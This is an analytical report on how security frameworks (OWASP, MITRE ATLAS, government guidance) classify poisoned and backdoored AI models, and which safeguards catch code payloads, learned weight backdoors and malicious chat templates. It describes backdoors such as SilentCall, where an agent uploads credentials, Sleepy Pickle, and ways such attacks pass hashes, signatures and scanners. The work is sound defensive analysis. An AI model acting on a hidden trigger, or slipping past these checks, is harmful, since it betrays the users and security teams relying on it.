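OWASP recommends signatures and file hashes to make up for the lack of reliable information about where a model came from. These can reveal that someone has altered a publisher's model, but they don't help when the publisher is the attacker.

Speakers at the organisation's own conference, OWASP Global AppSec USA (2026), made the same criticism in November, pointing out that a signature proves who published a model but not what its weights contain. To demonstrate this, they built an architectural backdoor for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model from Cisco, by inserting only 136 kilobytes of new weights between two of its layers. According to the speakers, the backdoor passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, presumably because the original weights don't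 change.

The two 2025 entries list 20 safeguards, none of which is to use a safer file format, turn on PyTorch's weights-only mode or scan a model file for dangerous instructions. The closest is a script related to Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors. OWASP includes it because HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use such a service to insert malware into other people's models. That is a useful warning about how to convert files safely, but OWASP never advises readers to convert them.

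### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 at the start of August. Supply Chain is now LLM04:2026, and Data and Model Poisoning is LLM05:2026. The most detailed summary of the two categories is *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* by HackerDNA, a company that teaches hacking. According to this summary, pickle files that run code on loading now come under Supply Chain, and backdoors activated by a trigger phrase come under Poisoning. This corrects the main fault of the 2025 edition.

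The advice seems to have improved too. HackerDNA reports that OWASP now discusses safer file formats. On poisoning, it explains that behavioural testing gives weak assurance because backdoors can lie dormant, and that the owner of a poisoned model can't simply patch it but has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. That agrees with the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor.

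There is still some overlap. According to HackerDNA's paraphrase, OWASP warns that safer formats reduce the supply-chain risk but don't eliminate it, because a backdoor can also be in an ONNX computation graph. Such a backdoor, of which ShadowLogic is an example, doesn't give an attacker control of the computer. A reader who has just learned that pickle files can run any code might assume that an ONNX graph can too, and so underestimate how much a safer format helps.

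The security company Invicti describes a similar division in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), where the Supply Chain entry "includes artifact-trust failure" and the Poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". These phrases are vaguer than HackerDNA's examples. A model with a learned backdoor is surely also an artifact that its user shouldn't have trusted, so a reader with only this summary could put it under either entry.

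A third OWASP entry, Excessive Agency, is also relevant to attacks like SilentCall. HackerDNA explains that OWASP traces this risk to tools with unnecessary functions, accounts with unnecessary permissions and actions that need no human approval. Fixing any of these could stop a backdoored agent from uploading credentials, even if nobody had discovered the backdoor. The entry rose from sixth to third in the new edition.

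The rankings are weak evidence of which risk is worse. Supply Chain is one place above Poisoning, but it also covers attacks unrelated to model files, such as registering the names of software packages that coding assistants make up. OWASP also gave a community vote three times as much weight as its data on real incidents.

The 2025 wording will probably stay in use for some time. OWASP's main page for the list still listed the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, when Eric (2026) last checked it for *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*. The eight-government guidance also links to the 2025 edition.

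### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS. It divides the most relevant entry, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), into four techniques and gives each a maturity rating. The ratings rise from Feasible through Demonstrated to Realized, which means attackers have used the technique in real incidents.

| Technique | What the attacker changes | Rating |
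| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison AI Model | The weights | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | Layers, the computation graph, or processing before and after the model | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware | The model file, by adding malicious code | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Chat templates, tokenizer settings, tool-call formats and similar parts | Demonstrated |

The MITRE ATLAS scheme is better than OWASP's 2025 entries because each technique corresponds to a different part of the download. The Embed Malware technique closely matches an ordinary code payload. ATLAS notes that a model file may contain instructions as well as weights, that pickle files can contain unsafe calls, and that a model containing malware may still work as expected. Malware stored in the weights, as in EvilModel, could also come under this technique.

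Poison AI Model is a looser match for a learned backdoor. It covers any harmful change to the weights, including one that makes the whole model worse, and it doesn't mention triggers. MITRE ATLAS includes the idea of a trigger in its general description of Manipulate AI Model, which refers to malicious behaviour "only for selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". A separate entry, Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), mentions backdoors that specific inputs activate. The catalogue's material on learned backdoors is therefore spread across several entries.

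#### Reading the ratings

The labels Realized for malware and Demonstrated for poisoned weights fit the public record. Criminals have uploaded pickle files that install remote access trojans, while researchers created all the learned backdoors described earlier.

But MITRE ATLAS also gives the broad entry Manipulate AI Model a rating of Realized, probably because one of its four techniques has that rating. Someone who cites the broad entry as proof that attackers are planting learned backdoors could therefore be relying on malware incidents. Training Data Poisoning is also rated Realized, but it includes any harmful tampering with training data, so the rating doesn't show that an attacker has ever planted a working backdoor outside a demonstration.

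A rating doesn't measure how common or serious an attack is. Poisoned weights may also be harder to confirm in the wild than malware, because a security company can find a reverse shell by reading a file, while a hidden behaviour may go unnoticed until someone happens to use the trigger.

The rating for Modify Prompt Construction Logic may already be out of date. MITRE added this technique on 31 July 2026, almost four months before attackers published the malicious GGUF templates on Hugging Face. Their publication seems to be a good reason to raise the rating to Realized, though it isn't clear whether any of the templates harmed anyone.

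MITRE ATLAS explains that formats such as GGUF can package chat templates with the weights, and that an attacker can use a template to insert hidden instructions or redirect an agent's tools "without changing model weights". Examining the weights is therefore not enough. Neither of OWASP's 2025 entries mentions chat templates.

#### The broader entries

ATLAS also classifies attacks by how they reach the victim, and this classification groups the two risks together. Under AI Supply Chain Compromise, the entry Model (AML.T0010.003) says that loading a model often means running saved code, and that attackers can compromise models with "traditional malware, or through some adversarial AI techniques". This covers both risks but doesn't explain how they differ, and "adversarial AI techniques" is a very general phrase for changing a model's behaviour.

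MITRE rewrote the entry Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) on the same day it added the entry on prompts. The new version covers serialized models, chat templates, configuration and anything else in a download that the computer might run or that might shape the model's behaviour. MITRE says an unsafe artifact may exploit "deserialization or another software vulnerability" to run code on the host, or may use intended features of the runtime to alter the model's context, its answers or an agent's actions.

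That distinction depends on whether the attack exploits a bug, so it is close to, but not the same as, the one between attacking the host and attacking the model's behaviour. Pickle's function calls and the trust_remote_code option are intended features, and either can give an attacker control of the host. Updating software to fix bugs is therefore not enough to protect the host.

Broad catalogue entries are reasonable because analysts often know that a download was malicious before they know why. The parent entry in MITRE ATLAS, User Execution, is explicitly broad, since the result may be "host code execution or malicious AI behavior". But an incident report should give more than the broad number, because a company that receives an alert labelled only AML.T0011.000 can't tell whether it needs to rebuild a computer and change every password or just replace a chat template.

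Outdated references to ATLAS entries can cause similar trouble. A Japanese translation of OWASP's *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)* links to AML.T0018 under the name "Backdoor ML Model". ATLAS now calls that entry Manipulate AI Model, and it includes malware in pickle files, so a reader who follows the link to learn about poisoning will find both risks there. Invicti reports that OWASP has replaced the links in each entry with one appendix that covers nine frameworks and records which version of each it used. This should make it easier to notice when the meaning of an entry number has changed.

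### Guidance from eight governments

Australia's government produced the most careful of the official texts in 2025, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US put their names to it. One copy is NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It has separate entries for three risks in downloaded models, each with a question for organisations to consider and a code from NIST, the US standards agency:

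| Risk | What the attacker does | Key question | NIST code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serialisation attack | Adds malicious code to the model package | "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" | Part of NISTAML.05 |
| Model poisoning | Changes the model to make it worse, bias it or hide a trigger in it | "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 |
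| Stegomalware | Hides pieces of malware in the weights or metadata | "How do you ensure a model is not hiding malware?" | Part of NISTAML.05 |

The agencies say that a serialisation attack "activates when a user loads the contents", and that the malicious code can also be in an installation script, a preprocessing step or another component that comes with the model. They define backdoor poisoning as a hidden trigger that makes the model behave abnormally, though the model performs normally without it. This covers both conditions in the definition of a learned backdoor. They correctly classify their case study of malicious files on a sharing platform as a serialisation attack.

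The key questions are weaker because a supplier could answer the first two in the same way, for example with a checksum, without explaining whether the file can run code or whether anyone has looked for hidden triggers. The agencies suggest using the guidance to draw up questions for suppliers, so some organisations may well copy these questions. More specific ones would be "Can loading this model run code?" and "How have you looked for behaviour that appears only with a trigger?"

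NCSC New Zealand's entry on stegomalware makes a threat like EvilModel sound simpler than it is. According to the entry, loading or running such a model "could allow reconstruction and execution of malicious code", but another program has to extract the malware from EvilModel's weights and start it. The introduction to the chapter on models also slightly blurs the distinction between the two risks by listing "embedding of malicious code" among the effects of changing a model's parameters. Malware can be hidden in the weights this way, but the much more common payload in a pickle file is not added by changing parameters.

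#### Whether the safeguards match

The guidance lists 11 safeguards for models. The agencies don't sort them by risk, but they usually say which risk each one addresses.

Of NCSC New Zealand's recommendations, secure file formats best match the risk they address, which is serialisation attacks. NCSC recommends formats that can't run code, formats that store only weights, and safe loading options, all of which are missing from OWASP's 2025 entries. It says these rarely have significant downsides, which is a little optimistic because many older pickle models don't load in PyTorch's weights-only mode. It also recommends "immutable graph formats", in which the computation graph can't change. These can keep out ordinary malicious code, but an attacker can build a backdoor into the graph before publishing it.

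The agencies recommend model scanners for finding "malicious content or stegomalware" and don't present them as a defence against poisoning. They also warn that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify. Published tests of the same scanners disagree enough to justify that warning.

For poisoning, they recommend performance testing and write that malicious changes to a model "can be hard to detect before testing". Testing may reveal a model that has become worse in general, but it reveals a learned backdoor only if a test happens to include the trigger, so the wording gives too strong an impression of what testing can find. Their advice to monitor inputs and outputs after deployment is more useful against backdoors, because a monitor can catch the harmful action when the trigger appears. A monitor of this kind caught all the malicious tool calls in the SilentCall experiments.

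NCSC New Zealand also recommends checksums and signatures, but it is more careful about them than OWASP. Its chapter on data explains that these methods only compare a copy with its source, so they don't reveal changes made before publication. Its section on models refers back to that explanation.

The agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can disrupt malware in its structure. They extend the advice to "some poisoning" attacks. The limit to "some" matters because a little fine-tuning can break stored malware but leave a learned backdoor intact.

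They also write that adversarial training makes a model more resistant to poisoned data. That may be true while a developer is building a model, but adversarial training could backfire on a downloaded model that already has a backdoor, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*.

#### The NIST codes

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives each type of attack a code. NCSC New Zealand's mapping puts serialisation attacks and stegomalware under the same broad code, NISTAML.05, and the agencies write "part of" to acknowledge that the fit is rough. The mapping gives model poisoning three narrower codes, including NISTAML.051, a subdivision of NISTAML.05, and gives data poisoning five others.

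The taxonomy therefore separates kinds of poisoning more finely than it separates malware from poisoning, at least as the agencies apply it. If a company labels its incidents with these codes, a search for NISTAML.05 could return both a pickle file that stole passwords and a model with a hidden trigger. Someone would have to read the descriptions to find only the pickle files.

### Microsoft's two-way distinction

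Microsoft's February 2026 post on its backdoor detector distinguishes malware in a model's code from "model poisoning" in the weights. It describes malware scanning as the defence against malicious code and the new detector as the defence against poisoning.

Distinguishing the two risks is easier in Microsoft's post than in a general guide, because Microsoft was introducing a tool for detecting backdoors and had to explain why malware scanning couldn't detect them. The post's two categories also leave no obvious place for a malicious chat template, which changes neither the weights nor the Python code. But a reader of the post is unlikely to think that a clean malware scan rules out a backdoor.

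### How the merged wording spreads

Counts of malicious files sometimes appear as evidence about learned backdoors. Trend Micro correctly reports that a JFrog study found malicious code in 400 of more than a million Hugging Face models, or fewer than 1 in 2,500. But it cites this figure just before introducing "backdoored AI models", which it defines as models that behave normally until a specific trigger appears.

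JFrog searched for malicious code, so its count doesn't measure how common models with learned backdoors are. The true number on the site could be far below 400 or far above it. Trend Micro understands the difference, since it warns in the same article that inspecting a file without running the model doesn't reveal such backdoors. But a hurried reader could still conclude that researchers had found 400 models with learned backdoors.

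Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* mixes the two risks differently, by including code payloads in a guide about poisoned data. It discusses models that recognise their own backdoor triggers, then moves straight to a section called "Poisoned Models", which describes models with "hidden payloads that can execute reverse shell connections or insert arbitrary code".

The first two safeguards Promptfoo then lists are sandboxing the model from untrusted data and tracking where data came from with OWASP CycloneDX or ML-BOM, tools for listing an AI system's components. They closely match the third and first safeguards in OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry, so Promptfoo probably adapted them from there. Neither would stop a reverse shell in a pickle file. OWASP covered pickling in an entry about data but gave only data and testing advice, and Promptfoo's guide repeats this mismatch.

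The opposite mistake is to treat a clean result from a pickle scanner as protection against poisoning. This is easy to do when one name covers both risks. For example, a team could satisfy a policy to "scan all models for poisoning" with a tool that never checks the values of the weights.

### The texts compared

| Text | Names both risks? | Defines them separately? | Gives each the right safeguards? |
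| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP, LLM04:2025 | Yes, in one paragraph | Partly; describes both correctly but never defines model poisoning | No; nothing for pickle files, and mostly data controls for backdoors |
| OWASP, LLM03:2025 | Yes, but without mentioning pickle | No; three scenarios mix them | Partly; signatures and hashes can expose altered copies |
| OWASP's 2026 edition, as HackerDNA summarises it | Yes | Mostly, in two entries | Mostly; safer formats for pickle files, retraining or replacement for poisoned models |
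| MITRE ATLAS, Manipulate AI Model | Yes | Yes, with further entries for architecture and prompts | Lists safeguards separately from techniques |
| MITRE ATLAS, Model and Unsafe AI Artifacts | Yes, in general terms | No; both entries are deliberately broad | Lists safeguards separately from techniques |
| Eight-government guidance from NCSC New Zealand | Yes | Yes, with a third entry for stegomalware | Mostly; too optimistic about testing for backdoors |
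| NIST codes, as NCSC New Zealand applies them | Yes | Partly; malware shares a broad code with one kind of poisoning | The codes only classify attacks |
| Microsoft's February 2026 post | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no category for chat templates |

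## Whether one "poisoned model" category is justified, and which safeguards cover which risk

A single "poisoned model" category makes sense when a company is deciding whether to download a model. It doesn't help much in deciding what to check afterwards, because most safeguards work well against either code payloads or learned backdoors, but not both.

### The case for one category

One argument for a single category is that both risks can arrive in the same download, since a model repository may contain a code payload, a learned backdoor or both. Trend Micro's list of "types of model backdoors" groups them together. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, so it includes both a reverse shell in a pickle file and poisoned training data. But risks that arrive together can't necessarily be caught by the same check, just as antivirus software isn't expected to catch a fraudulent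 invoice that comes in the same email as a virus. The routes also differ slightly, since poisoned web pages can get into an honest developer's training data long before there is a model to download.

The same person usually decides whether to trust the publisher, and that decision covers everything in the repository. New Zealand's NCSC calls choosing reputable providers a simple and effective way to reduce the risk of malicious changes, though not a complete one. It may be the only check a small company makes. But trusting a publisher means judging both that it is honest and that it knows what is in its model. An honest publisher can read every Python file in its repository, but not all the web text it trained on. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. A good reputation is therefore better evidence against code payloads than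 against learned backdoors.

Provenance controls, such as signatures and hashes, also reduce both risks. If someone replaces a publisher's file, the hash changes whether the new file contains malware or altered weights. However, these controls don't help when the publisher is the attacker or has unknowingly trained on poisoned data. They also work on any kind of file, so this overlap is a weak reason to treat the two risks as one.

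The best argument for a single category is that one attack can combine the two, as Sleepy Pickle does when its payload rewrites the weights during loading. Trail of Bits adds that any malicious pickle file a program loads alongside a clean model can alter that model in memory, so a team that inspects only the model could miss the attack. Trail of Bits concludes that companies must assess models and the software around them together. That is good advice, but it doesn't require a single category. Explaining Sleepy Pickle takes both terms, because the payload installs the backdoor and a defender needs to know which of them is still present.

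### The case for two categories

The main reason to separate the risks is that different tools detect them. A file scanner's result doesn't depend on the values of the weights, and a backdoor detector doesn't look for malicious code. A company therefore needs both checks before it runs a model, even if a vendor sells them as one product. A network monitor might notice stolen passwords leaving the company whichever attack sent them, but only once the model is running.

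Timing is a weaker reason to separate the two. Code payloads usually run when a model loads, and learned backdoors act when someone uses the model, but a code payload can also act later. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, the payload replaced a function during loading and later added phishing links to the model's web-page summaries.

The two attacks also differ in what they can reach, since a learned backdoor controls only the model's output. The best objection to this distinction is SilentCall, in which an agent uploaded credentials through its own tools. The difference therefore depends on how a company uses the model, and is large for a chatbot with no tools but small for a coding agent with a command line and access to passwords.

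Removal differs too, since converting a file to safetensors removes a pickle payload but preserves a backdoor in the weights. Payloads can also persist, however, which weakens this distinction. Trail of Bits describes a variant called Sticky Pickle, which copies its payload into later versions of the model and disguises the code from scanners. Even if most companies would respond to either attack by deleting the model and downloading a different one, after a code payload they would also have to rebuild the computer and change its passwords. A company that has spent months fine-tuning the model would lose that work by deleting it, so it would care a great deal whether conversion was enough.

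Finally, as far as anyone knows, attackers have used code payloads much more often than learned backdoors. Rapid7 mentions malicious pickle files that installed Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, security-testing tools that criminals also use. All the learned backdoors described in earlier sections came from researchers. But backdoors are harder to notice, so the record may be misleading, and New Zealand's NCSC cites joint reporting that adversaries are already poisoning training data. That poisoning may not involve backdoors, since poisoned data can also just make a model worse or more biased, and the guidance names no model in which anyone found a trigger. The record is a good reason to deal with pickle files first, but not to assume that backdoors are absent.

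The reasons for using one category are about how a bad model gets in, and the reasons for using two are mostly about what to do about it. A company's risk list could reasonably have one heading, "untrusted models", with separate entries under it for code, weights and bundled logic. "Poisoned models" would be a worse heading, because many readers would take it to mean only the weights.

### Safeguards against three threats

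A table of safeguards needs a separate column for bundled logic, such as chat templates, because a malicious template can get past checks on both code and weights.

| Safeguard | Code payload | Learned backdoor | Altered bundled logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe formats | Strong: safetensors has no place for instructions, although Python files in the repository can still run. | None: conversion copies the backdoor with the numbers. | None: the template comes in a separate file or, with GGUF, inside the model file. |
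| Isolated loading | Partial: the payload runs but finds little to steal or damage. | None: the backdoor acts later, when someone uses the model. | Slight: isolation contains code that escapes from a template, but not hidden instructions. |
| File scanning | Partial: good scanners catch most known methods, but attackers can evade them. | None: the verdict doesn't depend on the weights. | Partial: it helps only if the scanner reads templates and configuration. |
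| Signing and hashes | Partial: they reveal code that someone added after signing. | Partial: they reveal weights that someone changed after signing. | Partial: they reveal a changed template if the signature covers it. |
| Bill of materials for AI | Slight: it helps a company find every system that uses a known bad file. | Slight: it may name the training data and parent model, but not the trigger. | Slight: it may record a hash, but few entries describe a template. |
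| Backdoor detection | None: running the detector may even set off the payload. | Partial: current methods find some backdoors, mostly in fairly small models. | Slight: a detector can notice the effect only if it uses the altered template. |
| Behaviour testing | None: the payload runs before the first test question. | Slight: a test reveals the backdoor only if it includes the trigger. | Slight: a test catches an instruction that is always present, but probably not one with a rare trigger. |
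| Limits on tools and network access at run time | Partial: they can stop stolen data from leaving, if they also apply during loading. | Partial: they block harmful actions but not wrong answers. | Partial: they block the same actions when the order comes from a template. |

The only "strong" entry is for safe formats against code payloads. Signing and run-time limits are the only safeguards rated at least "partial" in all three columns. Because neither depends on finding the malicious part, both work against these different attacks, but neither can show that a model is harmless.

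### What a model signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The publisher signs the file with a secret *private key*, and users check the signature with a matching *public key*. Models need a slightly different procedure than ordinary programs do because they often consist of many large files. The main standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

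The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a *manifest*. It then signs the whole manifest:

manifest = (file 1, hash of file 1), (file 2, hash of file 2), …

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model. The user's software checks that the signature matches the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. If one weight or one line of a listed template has changed, the check fails.

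A thief who steals a private key can sign malware in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing system, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that expire quickly. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the publisher proves its identity by logging in to an existing account, and Sigstore records the identity and signature in a public log. A publisher whose account has been misused can find the unauthorized signature there.

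The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a model. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both an identity and the service that verifies it. The creators of PoisonGPT could have signed it as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. The check would have failed only for a user who specified the real EleutherAI.

A valid signature therefore proves that a particular identity approved these exact files, but not that they are harmless. If the publisher of the earlier spam filter signs the copy that has −10 for "quembit", that signature is just as valid as one on the clean copy. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The coalition proposes that publishers also sign statements about how they trained a model or how it scored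 on a test. A signature makes it harder for the publisher to deny later that it made such a statement, but doesn't prove that the statement is true.

The coalition recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. It also suggests that companies combine signature checks with other rules, such as a ban on pickle files. But it overstates the benefit of signing when it says this completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. A hub could alter the model and remove its signature, and a user who accepts unsigned models wouldn't notice.

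#### Files that the signature doesn't cover

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output users received from fifteen text and image systems by altering a wrapper script, which handles the text going into and out of the model, and a configuration file that the script reads. They didn't change the weights, so a signature on the weights alone would have stayed valid. Signing every file would expose such changes in an altered copy, but not if the original publisher made them.

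The OpenSSF format can cover the whole repository, but the coalition notes that users may verify only the parts they need. That saves time when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. However, a user who checks only the weights would miss an altered template.

Quantized copies are a bigger gap. A volunteer's GGUF version contains different numbers from the original, so its hash is different and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The volunteer can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can just as validly sign a backdoored copy. To check that the copy comes from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

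Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion reliably. This is partly because the format has no field for details such as the compiler. By a generous count, the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 repositories.

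The missing details affect the weights because processors round differently. Some calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This small difference can change the scale the quantizer uses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. Converting the model on a different computer can then produce a different hash, just as tampering would.

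This problem seems fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher, using the details on the model pages, and only one file matched. When they used the same rounding behaviour and the same precision for each array, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard x86 processor. Turning off the one-step calculation made the converted files agree across the two types of computer in their main test, and it barely changed the quality of the one model they checked for this.

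Even an exact match proves only that the volunteer converted the original faithfully. If the original has a backdoor, the copy will probably have it too. The attack in *Mind the Gap* would also pass, because faithful quantization activates bad behaviour that the original doesn't show.

#### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These models carry a "Signed" badge in the catalogue. The badge doesn't show whether the files on a user's disk are the ones NVIDIA signed, but users can verify this with free software.

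OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated the standard into Google's Kaggle, though it describes that work as partly experimental. Signing is less common elsewhere. Trend Micro writes that publishers rarely sign open models and that users are rarely required to check hashes. A company that accepted only signed models today would have to reject a large share of available models.

### Bills of materials for AI

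A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a program. A version for AI, often called an AIBOM, adds details such as the model's producer, parent model and training data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that standards bodies, government agencies and industry are increasingly discussing AIBOMs.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum contents for a bill of materials. Its 13 entries for models include the producer, the licence, the training methods and a hash of the weights or other files. Other entries cover datasets and security measures. The group states that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and needs to be used with tools such as vulnerability scanners.

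None of the 13 entries specifically covers whether loading the model can run code or what its chat template does. Even a complete list would reveal little about a learned backdoor. A developer might correctly list a huge collection of web pages as training data, but that wouldn't show whether 250 of them were poisoned. An attacker can also leave the poisoned data off the list.

A bill of materials is more useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, a company with good records can look up the model's hash and find every product that uses it. The entry for the parent model could also lead the company to fine-tuned versions, which would have different hashes.

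Most public models don't come with enough information for a good list. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. The lowest score was 47, largely for basic details such as the model's name, so 54 is lower than it sounds. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful.

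The tool may have caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe, and the researchers acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results. They also generated the lists themselves, so the study doesn't show how many publishers provide one. But the study's main advice is sound, and a company shouldn't assume an AIBOM is complete just because it exists.

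### Isolated loading and run-time limits

Isolated loading means opening an untrusted model on a machine that has nothing worth stealing, such as a temporary virtual machine with no passwords, no internet connection and no access to other company files. If a pickle payload runs there, it can damage only the virtual machine, which the company deletes afterwards.

If an engineer uses an isolated machine to convert a Sleepy Pickle file to safetensors and opens the file in the ordinary way, the machine is unharmed but the new file contains a learned backdoor. Even on an isolated machine, the engineer should therefore extract the weights without running the file's instructions, or at least use PyTorch's weights-only mode.

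Run-time limits apply after the model is loaded and give the program only the access it needs. A model that summarises documents doesn't need a command line, and a coding agent can usually work without the company's cloud passwords. Limits like these would have stopped SilentCall's upload, and they work just as well when the instruction comes from a malicious template.

Network limits have to be narrow. The ARTEX malware sent stolen passwords to a Hugging Face repository, so a company that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped it. Even narrow limits wouldn't stop the Trail of Bits payload that responds to a secret word, because it returns users' data in the application's normal answers, which a firewall has to let through. Network limits also can't correct a wrong answer, so a model that gives medical advice would need a person or another system to check what it says.

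### A policy that promises too much

Suppose a company's policy is to scan every downloaded model and accept only safetensors files, which is a better policy than many companies have. The table shows what would happen to four malicious models under this policy.

| Malicious model | Scan | Safetensors rule | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pickle file that opens a reverse shell | Probably raises an alarm | Rejects the file | Stopped |
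| Safetensors weights with a backdoor like SilentCall's | Finds nothing | Accepts the file | Gets in |
| Clean safetensors weights with a malicious chat template | Finds nothing unless the scanner reads templates | Accepts the weights | Probably gets in |
| Clean safetensors weights with a Python file that steals passwords | May or may not recognise the code | Accepts the weights | May get in, and runs if a developer allows custom code |

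The policy reliably stops only the first model, and it would do so even if the scanner missed the payload. But an engineer trying to help might still run the payload by converting the rejected file to safetensors.

The fourth model shows why "accept only safetensors" is too vague. The rule covers the weights, but a developer downloads a whole repository. Scanning may not catch malicious code in the other files, as the second ARTEX model demonstrated, and developers sometimes have a good reason to allow custom code.

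A more accurate policy would be:

> Staff may use a downloaded model only if its publisher supplies the weights as safetensors, a scan of all its files finds no known malicious code, and the security team has reviewed any Python code and chat template. These checks reduce the risk from malicious code and altered templates, but they do not detect backdoors in the weights. Every downloaded model must therefore run without access to passwords, and with only the tools and network connections it needs.

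The new policy still rejects the pickle file, and its wording rules out the engineer's conversion. A careful reviewer should catch the malicious template and the password stealer, though either could get through if well disguised. The backdoored model still gets in, but it has no passwords to upload. If its backdoor made it write insecure code instead, the policy would not stop it.
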